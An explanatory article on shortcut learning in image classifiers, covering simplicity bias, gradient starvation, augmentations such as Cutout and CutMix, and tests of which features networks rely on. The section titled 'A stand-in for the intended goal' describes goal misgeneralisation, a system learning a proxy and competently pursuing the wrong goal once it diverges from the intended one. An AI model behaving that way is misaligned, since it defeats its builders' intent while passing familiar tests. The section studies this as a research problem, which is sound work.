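# Removing or altering the features image classifiers rely on, so that they learn others

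## What features are and why networks learn only some of them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "horse". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which people train on labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. The labels include the right answer for each picture but not the reason for it, and networks often learn to rely on whatever cue is easiest to learn, such as the meadow behind the cow, the colour of a digit or the brightness of the sky. One way to correct this is to remove or alter the easy cue in the training pictures, train again, and check whether the network has learned something else.

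The program receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

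Training starts from random weights. For each picture the loss measures how far off the network is, most often as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it nears zero. Training lowers the average over all N pictures,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

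where x is a picture, y its label and θ stands for the weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small batch of pictures, works out which change to the weights would lower their loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. "Ordinary training" will mean minimising this average on the unaltered training images; papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Any property of the pictures that lowers the average will do.

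Most practitioners also use data augmentation, which means randomly cropping, mirroring or recolouring the pictures during training while keeping their labels. Each change rests on an assumption, for example that a mirrored cow is still a cow, and makes the network depend less on the features that the change scrambles. The network can still rely on features that remain, such as the grass in a cropped and mirrored picture of a cow in a meadow.

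### Cows on grass

A feature is a measurable property of an image that carries information about its label, whether or not a person would notice it. In a set of photographs labelled "cow" or "no cow", with most of the cows in meadows, the features include the animal's outline, the texture of its hide and the green grass around its feet. The outline is a core feature because it is part of what "cow" means and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. The grass is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but may stop doing so in other settings, such as photographs of cows on a beach.

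*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence than these few photographs. It used camera traps, which stay in one place and photograph passing animals automatically, so each location has its own nearly constant background. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of test images from the locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations, despite random crops, flips and colour distortion during training. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The background therefore accounts for much of the error, but the error rate at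 new locations was still more than double the rate at training locations. Lighting and camera type also vary by location, and cropping does not remove those differences. Researchers still use the data for this comparison; *WildIng* (2026), for example, reports accuracy separately for the two sets of locations.

Whether the grass is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for, which the pixels don't show. For someone sorting holiday photographs by landscape, the grass is the useful feature and the cow is misleading. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its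 accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fitted the training data, so the network could not infer from the examples which rule was intended. The paper describes that choice as "in the eye of the beholder".

Attempts to define a shortcut formally also depend on the intended use. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three notions of a shortcut in the literature: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can overturn. Their own definition compares two features on pairs of images where one feature differs and the other stays the same. A feature is a shortcut relative to the other if the model wrongly relies on it more often than on the other. A core feature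 takes equal values on two images exactly when the images share their true label. Applying this definition therefore requires someone to supply the true labels, and in doing so to specify the intended use.

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a benchmark from 2020, a classifier must label photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Each bird appears against either water or land, which makes four groups. Suppose 95 of every 100 images in each class show the bird against its usual background. A classifier that uses only the background then scores 95% on average but 0% on waterbirds against land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 0% here.

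### The preference for easy features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to use the simplest features that lower the loss and to leave other predictive ones unused. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on it that later papers keep returning to. Each image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit was always a zero and the photograph always showed a car. In the other the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. Either half was thus enough, or nearly enough, to tell the classes apart.

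They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified them perfectly. At test time they scrambled one half of each image by replacing it with the same half of a random image, so that it no longer carried information about the label. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is 1 when the network ranks every image of one class above every image of the other, and 0.5 when it guesses. With the photographs scrambled, the AUC stayed at 1.00. With the digits scrambled, it dropped to between 0.50 and 0.53. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

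Shah and colleagues also built numerical data in which simplicity has an exact meaning, unlike the intuitive sense in which digits are simpler than photographs. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one threshold, while a "slab" feature needs several because the classes alternate along its range. When the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one. They kept using it even when it was the worse predictor. On data where the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each slab feature allowed 100%, networks of six sizes ended at 94 to 95%, even after a search over 180 training settings.

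The usual remedies failed on these data. Changing the optimiser made no difference, nor did regularisation, which penalises large weights or switches off units at random during training. Averaging several networks did not help when a single noisy feature was the simplest, because every network in the ensemble had learned that feature and they all made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause errors, made the networks somewhat more robust but did not bring in the complex features. Starting from a network that already used the slab features did help in part. So did something cruder: when Shah and colleagues deleted the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the slab features and reached 100%. The networks had the capacity and the data all along, and the easy feature stood in the way. (The mechanism, which runs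 through the gradient, is the subject of the next section.)

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early evidence for simplicity bias came from semi-synthetic images because no general definition of a feature existed. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the joined-picture test with ten classes. The network was trained on the labels of the photographs, but its answers matched the digits about 99% of the time.

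A more useful refinement replaces "simple" with two quantities. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one of their synthetic tests the core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut had 64 times the scale. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. For wide two-layer networks they derive, with some approximations, how the two quantities trade off. If feature i has scale a_i and its class averages lie at distance μ_i from the midpoint, a network with ReLU units is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

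$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

Predictivity rises with μ, so a large enough scale can outweigh better prediction. A purely linear network shows no such difference in sensitivity.

In photographs, scale corresponds to how much of the picture a feature fills, and backgrounds fill a lot of it. On Waterbirds images, Hermann and colleagues found that a standard network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on the images where bird and background conflict. In some domains, the features that are easy for a network to learn may also be those that look large or coarse to a human, though this is not always so. On images where texture indicates the label, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks learn from a few low-frequency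 components, the slow changes in brightness across a picture, although the fine detail predicts the label better.

The amount of training data also matters, and here the picture from 2020 needs real correction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A candidate predictor p costs

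$$L(p) + N\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\big]$$

bits. L(p) is the length of the predictor's own description, N the number of training images, and the last factor the average number of extra bits per label that p wastes compared with the true probabilities p*. With few images the first term dominates and a crude predictor wins. As N grows, accuracy begins to pay for complexity. They tested this on digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark, and networks moved from the colour to the shape of the digit, and with still more data from the shape to the watermarks. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Shah's joined pictures are an extreme case of the same formula: the digit alone predicts every label, so the second term is already zero and more images give no reason to learn about trucks.

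Removing an easy feature may not make a network learn the core ones. The watermarks were harder to learn than the digits but were still a shortcut, so the harder features a network learns instead may be shortcuts.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that the bias is less absolute. Li and colleagues found that a network learned colour before digit shape, and that shortcut bias was lower with smaller training batches. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a capable network has fitted the shortcut, the few examples that contradict it gain influence and can overcome the preference. Even for the joined pictures, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the important features. The claim that networks rely only on the simplest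 feature therefore does not hold in general, but the weaker claim that they give easy features more weight than their predictivity warrants has held up well.

### A stand-in for the intended goal

This also matters for AI safety, because a system may learn a stand-in for the goal its builders intended. It will behave well as long as the two agree, so tests under familiar conditions will not expose the problem. When they differ, the system may competently pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and an image classifier is about the smallest system in which to study something like it.

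Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, built such a case in 2022 from an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognise sunny days. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network already trained on images with captions, on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. The classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. It no longer did so on pictures with a weaker link between tanks and light, and in the sample of 30 shown, it put more pictures without a tank than with one on the "tank" side. Their software then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels and did recognise the tanks. This is thin evidence for the method, since the post shows only a handful of pictures and leaves the technique for a later paper, but it does show that perfect training accuracy reveals little about which feature a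 network uses.

The company calls the skill it was after "concept extrapolation", which means taking a concept defined in a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a wider one. Its HappyFaces benchmark, from the same year, tests this. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images the word and the expression always agree, but in some of the unlabelled ones they conflict. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, so that a person can say which was meant. Waterbirds is easier because some of its labelled images contradict the shortcut, whereas none do in HappyFaces, so the choice between reading the word and reading the face has to come from outside the labels.

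Editing the training images is one way to influence which features a network learns. Someone who wants a cow classifier that works on beaches first finds out which features the trained network relies on, by measuring how much its accuracy or output changes when a feature is removed or altered. If it relies on grass, they remove or alter the grass in the training images, leaving the animals as intact as possible, and retrain. They then test the new network on cows in unfamiliar places, because it may have learned the shape of a cow or may have learned another background feature, such as a fence.

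## Why hiding one feature makes a network learn another

When Shah and colleagues deleted the one linear feature from their numerical data, the networks learned the slab features they had previously ignored. This happens because an example that a network already classifies with confidence produces very little gradient, so it barely changes the weights.

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that gives each image x a single score f(x), positive for the first class and negative for the second. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss for one image is then the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and a step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights θ by

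$$\Delta\theta=\eta\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\cdot y\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The last factor is the direction that raises the correct label's score. The fraction in front of it, which we call the push, sets how far the weights move. It equals one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. At the start of training, the margin m is near 0 and the push is about 0.5. When m is 4, the push is 0.018.

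Suppose every image contains an easy feature and a harder one, and the network has learned the easy one well enough to reach a margin of 4 everywhere. Each image now pushes on the second feature with a strength of 0.018, about a twenty-eighth of what it was at the start. If someone hides the easy feature in 30% of the images, and the network has learned nothing else, the margin of those images drops to 0 and the average push becomes

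$$0.7\times 0.018+0.3\times 0.5\approx 0.16,$$

or nine times as much. Over nine tenths of it comes from the altered images.

These figures describe only one moment in training. The push falls again as the network learns the second feature, and hiding the easy feature from the start would also have slowed the network's learning of it. The size of the push also depends a good deal on how thoroughly the edit hides the easy feature. If the edit only halves that feature's effect on the score, the altered images keep a margin of 2 and a push of 0.12, and the average push is 0.048, less than three times the original.

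### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its simplified data, every example has one feature and only a fraction also have a second. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. They work with very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of the weights, and split the training data into independent directions that serve as features. Feature j has a strength s_j, and z_j* is the response of the fully trained network to it. Feature i starves feature j if

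$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

that is, if strengthening feature i leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j, although feature j itself has not changed. They prove that this happens with two classes and two features when one feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the examples that carry them.

Those conditions are narrow, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. In the simplest one, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two sets of points in the plane, and the best boundary was a curve. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network stopped using the points' vertical position and relied only on the horizontal. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

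They also tested a remedy that changes the loss instead of the images. It penalises large output scores, which keeps the margins small and so stops the push to keep learning from fading. The test used coloured digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier relying on shape could not expect to beat 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and training with the penalty reached 68.4%. Ordinary training on greyscale copies reached 73.0%, so removing the easy feature worked better than changing the loss, at least when someone already knew which feature to remove. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because its settings were chosen with access to the test conditions.

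The network trained with the penalty learned the digits but also kept using colour. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. Hiding a feature in only some of the images probably has the same effect, which limits how much the second feature can help. If colour adds 4 to the score and shape adds 2, an image in which they disagree has a margin of −2, so the network still gets it wrong. Removing the colour from every training image avoids this, because no image then trains the network to use colour.

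Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that starvation protects a network from overfitting when the easy feature still predicts the label in use. Starvation can cause errors when that feature stops being reliable. They tested a variant of the penalty on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

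### Rare features and memorised noise

So far both features have been in the same image, but core features can also be spread over different images. For example, most of the cows in a training set may face right and only a few left. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) analyse this situation in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*. In their theoretical model, the network learns random noise instead of the rare feature because the noise is easier to learn.

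An image in the model is a set of patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch contains one of K core features, and the feature's sign gives the label. Feature k occurs in a share ρ_k of the n training images. Another patch contains strong noise of size σ, which is different in every image and unrelated to the label. The network can therefore fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, but only learning the feature helps it classify new images.

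Which of these happens depends on speed. For a two-layer network whose units respond to small inputs z in proportion to z^q, with q at least 3, Shen and colleagues estimate the two learning times as

$$t_{\text{feature}}\sim\frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\rho_k},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\sim\frac{n}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\sigma^q},$$

where σ₀ is the size of the random starting weights. All nρ_k images that share a feature push towards it together. Only one image pushes towards its own noise, but it does so with a strength of σ^q. The network memorises first when nρ_k is much smaller than σ^q. With 10,000 images and σ^q = 500, and ignoring constants, it would learn a feature that occurs in 5,000 images and memorise the images that carry a feature found in only 50. After that those 50 images have large margins, and their push is gone.

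Shen and colleagues prove that, without augmentation, the network has not learned the rare features by the time it first fits every training image, and that it misclassifies about half of the new images with those features. Their augmentation adds K − 1 transformed copies of each image. Each transformation turns one feature into another, as mirroring turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, so all the features become equally common. In the example, with K = 10, each would occur in 10,000 of 100,000 images. The network then learns all the features before it memorises the noise, and its error on new images is close to zero.

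The intervention here changes how often a feature occurs, which is different from hiding it. The theorem also requires transformations that exchange the features exactly, and each patch must contain far more numbers than the square of the number of images. It covers training only until the network first fits the data, so it does not rule out that longer training would pick up the rare features. The argument for shortcuts is only informal. Early in training, the network learns a shortcut at a rate that depends on how much the shortcut's frequency differs between the two classes, so an edit that makes the frequencies equal removes the push towards the shortcut.

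An edit can also help by making a feature harder to learn, even if the feature remains just as informative. In an experiment on small photographs of cats and dogs, Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to some of the images, in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. They then moved the row up or down at random by as much as two pixels in each pass through the data. For two of the three pairs of positions they tried, the row still identified the class perfectly whenever it was present, yet accuracy on clean test images improved.

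### Removing one of two features at random

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case closer to hiding a feature. In its model, every class has two core features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either one is enough to recognise the class. Most training images show both features, but a small fraction show mainly one.

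They compare ordinary training with training under an augmentation that, with some probability, picks one of the two features at random and greatly weakens it. After ordinary training, the network has learned one feature of each class and almost nothing of the other. Which feature it learns depends partly on the random starting weights. With the augmentation, it learns both. The two networks do equally well on new images that show both features, but on images with only one, the network trained with the augmentation is right nearly every time and the other about half the time.

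As in the worked example, a network that relies on noses cannot classify an image whose nose has been removed, so that image keeps its full effect on the weight updates until the network learns tails. The probability of removing a feature can be small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as the number of classes grows. The augmentation removes each feature some of the time, so nobody needs to know in advance which one the network will rely on.

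The crucial assumption is that the augmentation never removes both features from the same image. Li, Pan and colleagues justify it by noting that the features are in different places, so a random crop or blank patch will remove one much more often than both. That is reasonable for noses and tails, but less so for a bird's shape and plumage, which occupy the same pixels. The theorem also requires the augmentation to weaken a feature to less than 0.4 of its previous minimum strength. It assumes that both features are core features of comparable strength, so it does not cover a dominant shortcut beside a faint core feature.

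Li, Pan and colleagues measured test accuracy but not whether the trained networks used more features, so their experiments do not test the mechanism directly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a standard convolutional network (VGG-16) reached 63.69% without augmentation, 64.20% with random changes of colour, 66.86% with random blank patches and 69.27% with random crops. A second network and a second dataset gave the same ordering. These gains would look much the same if the augmentations helped for some other reason, such as the greater variety of training images.

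### Cutout and CutMix

Two common augmentations, Cutout and CutMix, hide part of an image regardless of what it shows. Cutout blanks a rectangle at a random position. CutMix fills the rectangle with the corresponding piece of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) works out which features a small two-layer network learns with each.

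Oh and Yun's data resemble those of Shen and colleagues, but the features have three levels of frequency and the noise has two strengths. Each image has one feature patch, one patch of strong noise and several patches of weaker background noise. The network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features. The table shows what Oh and Yun prove for each method and the accuracy they measured for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

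| Training | Common features | Rare features | Extremely rare features | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | learned | not learned | not learned | 95.16% |
| Cutout | learned | learned | not learned | 96.05% |
| CutMix | learned | learned | learned | 96.29% |

Ordinary training fits the images with rarer features by memorising their strong noise, and training for longer does not help. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one holds even when training continues for a very long time, because by then all the gradients are small. Cutout sometimes blanks the strong noise, and in those copies the rare feature is the quickest thing left to learn. Cutout cannot make the network learn extremely rare features this way, because there are too many patches of background noise to blank all at once.

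Cutout therefore helps in this model by hiding noise, not a competing feature. The gradient works the same way in both cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that hiding random rectangles will make a network replace a shortcut. A rectangle may miss the shortcut, and a large one may also hide the core feature. Oh and Yun point to this trade-off and suggest that removing the noise more precisely would help.

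At the minimum of the CutMix loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the score, no matter how rare the feature or how strong the noise in it. The network therefore learns every feature, but it also memorises the noise, which Oh and Yun acknowledge could hurt performance on real images.

They looked for the same pattern in photographs by training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and examining the misclassified images. A published score rates how typical each image is, with low values for images that are hard to classify. The misclassified images averaged 0.687 after ordinary training, 0.679 after Cutout and 0.670 after CutMix. The decrease fits the theory, but I consider it weak evidence because it is small and the remaining errors of any more accurate classifier will tend to be on harder images.

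### Augmentations that destroy the label

The usual rule for augmentation is that an altered image must keep its label. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue that sometimes breaking this rule can help a network learn more features. They studied contrastive learning, which uses no labels during the main training. The network receives two altered versions of each picture and learns to match them to each other rather than to versions of other pictures. If one feature is enough to find the match, training does little to teach the network the others.

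Researchers overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with digits, shapes or letters, so that each picture supported two tasks. A second network altered the pictures, and it learned to make altered versions of the same picture as hard as possible to match, within a fixed limit on how much it could change. It often scribbled over the digit until it was unreadable, and at other times left it readable. The researchers compared these alterations with a standard set of crops and colour changes designed by experts.

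With digits, replacing the standard set with the learned alterations raised accuracy on the photographs from 58.8% to 69.3%, and on the digits themselves from 86.7% to 94.3%. The network became better at recognising the digits even though the alterations kept destroying them. With shapes, accuracy on the photographs rose from 76.0% to 79.8%, and the network recognised every shape with either set. With letters, accuracy on the letters rose from 94.1% to 96.9%, but accuracy on the photographs fell from 74.8% to 71.9%. On plain photographs, the standard set was slightly better, at 86.2% against 84.5%, so the learned alterations are not stronger in general.

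Tamkin and colleagues also analyse a linear version of the task and show that adding noise to the easiest feature can speed up the learning of others. These results differ from the cow classifier in two ways. Accuracy here is measured by training a simple classifier on the network's internal activations afterwards, so it shows that a feature can be read from those activations, not that a network would rely on it. Contrastive learning also has no labels for an altered image to contradict, whereas a supervised network is still trained to answer "3" when the "3" in the image has been ruined.

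### When nothing else is left to learn

Hiding one feature makes a network learn another only if the image still contains a second feature that the network can learn. In Oh and Yun's model, each image has only one feature, so when Cutout blanks the patch containing it, only noise remains. They prove that the network still ends up classifying every altered training image correctly, which it can do only by memorising noise, and this does not help it classify new images.

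A network may be unable to memorise the pictures, for instance because each one is altered differently every time it is used. Suppose someone covers both the cow and the meadow with flat grey, and half of the grey pictures have the label "cow". Each picture pushes the network with a strength of 0.5, but the two halves push in opposite directions and cancel, so the network can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. The 0.16 in the worked example is therefore only the size of the push, which moves the network towards a second feature only if that feature is more common in one class than in the other among the altered images.

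Even when a second feature is present, the network can also fit noise instead of learning it, as happens with the extremely rare features under Cutout. By Shen and colleagues' rule of thumb, hiding the grass in 3,000 of 10,000 pictures does little to help the network learn a feature that appears in 1% of them. Only 30 of the pictures with hidden grass would contain the feature and train the network on it at full strength, and with σ^q at 500 the network would memorise those 30 before it learned the feature.

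Where several features remain, the push favours whichever the network can learn fastest, and the gradient contains nothing that marks a feature as core.

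## Finding out which features a network relies on

Hiding an easy feature requires knowing which one the network uses. Researchers test whether a feature is present, whether the network prefers it, or whether the network relies on it, and these tests can give different answers for the same network. Suppose grass adds 4 to the score for "cow" and the animal's outline adds 2. Both features are present, because a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations) can detect them. The network prefers grass, because it chooses the label that matches the grass when the two features point to different labels. Removing either feature from an ordinary picture of a cow does not lower accuracy, because the other is enough to keep the answer right. The reliance shows only in the score, which drops from 6 to 2 without the grass and to 4 without the outline.

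A probe can also find features that hardly affect the score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that earlier studies found shape information in the deeper layers of convolutional networks that did not consistently use it to classify.

### The cue-conflict test

For several years, the usual evidence on which features networks use came from a test of preference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which the four networks they tested had classified correctly. The photographs covered 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The researchers merged them into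 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then clicked on one of 16 icons.

The result is a ratio. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%. The networks, trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 22.1%. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

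The ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) ran another ImageNet network on these images in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*. Of its answers, 20.3% matched the shape and 53.3% matched the texture, so at least a quarter matched neither.

Burgert and colleagues find three faults in the method. The texture cue in an image also carries colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches it may not be due to texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so that cue covers a larger area, which matters because convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole image. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples of images in which the two cues are poorly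 separated.

The test has a more basic limitation, which better images would not remove. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous there, and still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. A network can also prefer shape in conflicts without depending on the overall outline any more than an ordinary network does. *The Shape of Events* (2026) examines a network that had learned to prefer shape by training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. When the researchers cut test images into squares and shuffled or rotated the squares, its accuracy fell about as much as that of an ordinary network.

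### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues used suppression instead of conflict. They weakened one kind of feature and measured how much accuracy the network kept. To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the outline but leaves parts such as a head fairly intact. To suppress local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, which breaks up the parts as well. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fur but keeping strong edges. For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

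They used the same 16 categories, with 50 photographs each. Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons, or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
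|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy without local shape and about a fifth without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 test results may have reflected this rather than a dependence on texture. With modern training, the same design did much better without local shape, so the dependence does not come from the design alone.

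However, any method that suppresses one feature also affects others to some extent. To check their methods, Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the fine variation in brightness that remained, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered image.

| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
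| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled squares, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated squares, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter thus leaves about half the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The 80% and the 28% therefore come from removing very different proportions of the two features. A filter that removed all the texture would probably reduce the network's performance more, but it would also damage the edges more, as the blurs in the table do. The scores for shuffled and rotated squares make those methods look slightly better than they are, because Burgert and colleagues cap each score at 1, which hides any fine detail that the new seams add.

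The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A network is likely to be most confident when several features agree, so these photographs may make it look less dependent on any single feature. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The finer classes make that task harder, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole difference from the results on the selected ones. The network kept more accuracy without texture than without local shape in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and stone walls, which have little characteristic outline.

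The comparison with people also depends on the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable category as the network's answer, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy without local shape, almost as much as people did, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 36%.

The features that networks rely on differ a good deal between kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. The networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy without local shape and little without texture or colour. Most of the medical networks relied strongly on colour. Those for blood cells and tissue samples also needed texture, and the chest X-rays were already greyscale. The satellite and aerial networks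 relied on texture more than the others did and also lost accuracy in greyscale, which makes sense for classes such as farmland.

Training explains part of this contrast. The networks for everyday photographs had mostly started from weights learned on ImageNet, while the others started from random weights. When the satellite networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less accuracy without texture or colour. A practitioner therefore has to run the test on the network and images in question, because the likely shortcut cannot be inferred from the type of network.

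### Traces left by the removal

Shuffling the squares of an image also adds straight seams. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these seams by drawing them onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the squares shuffled. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%. The seams therefore explain only part of the loss, though a large part for the ResNet-50, and they affect some networks far more than others.

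Marcu and Prügel-Bennett had already found this effect on CIFAR-10. When they shuffled the test images, all five of their ordinarily trained networks labelled many more images "truck", presumably because trucks have strong horizontal and vertical edges. They devised an index that rises when the new errors fall consistently into one class. It was 2.82 for the ordinary networks and 0.31 for networks trained with CutMix. They also compared two ImageNet networks that gave nearly the same shares of shape and texture answers on the cue-conflict images. On shuffled images, one reached 49.5% accuracy, and the other, which was trained on images mixed along irregular boundaries, reached 56.2%.

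This affects how to interpret the apparent benefit of modern training. According to training settings compiled by Burgert and colleagues, the eight networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy when local shape was suppressed, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. CutMix may have taught the networks to use more features, as Oh and Yun's theory would suggest, or it may only have accustomed them to straight seams. The networks also differ in many other ways, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentations resembling the suppression could affect the results.

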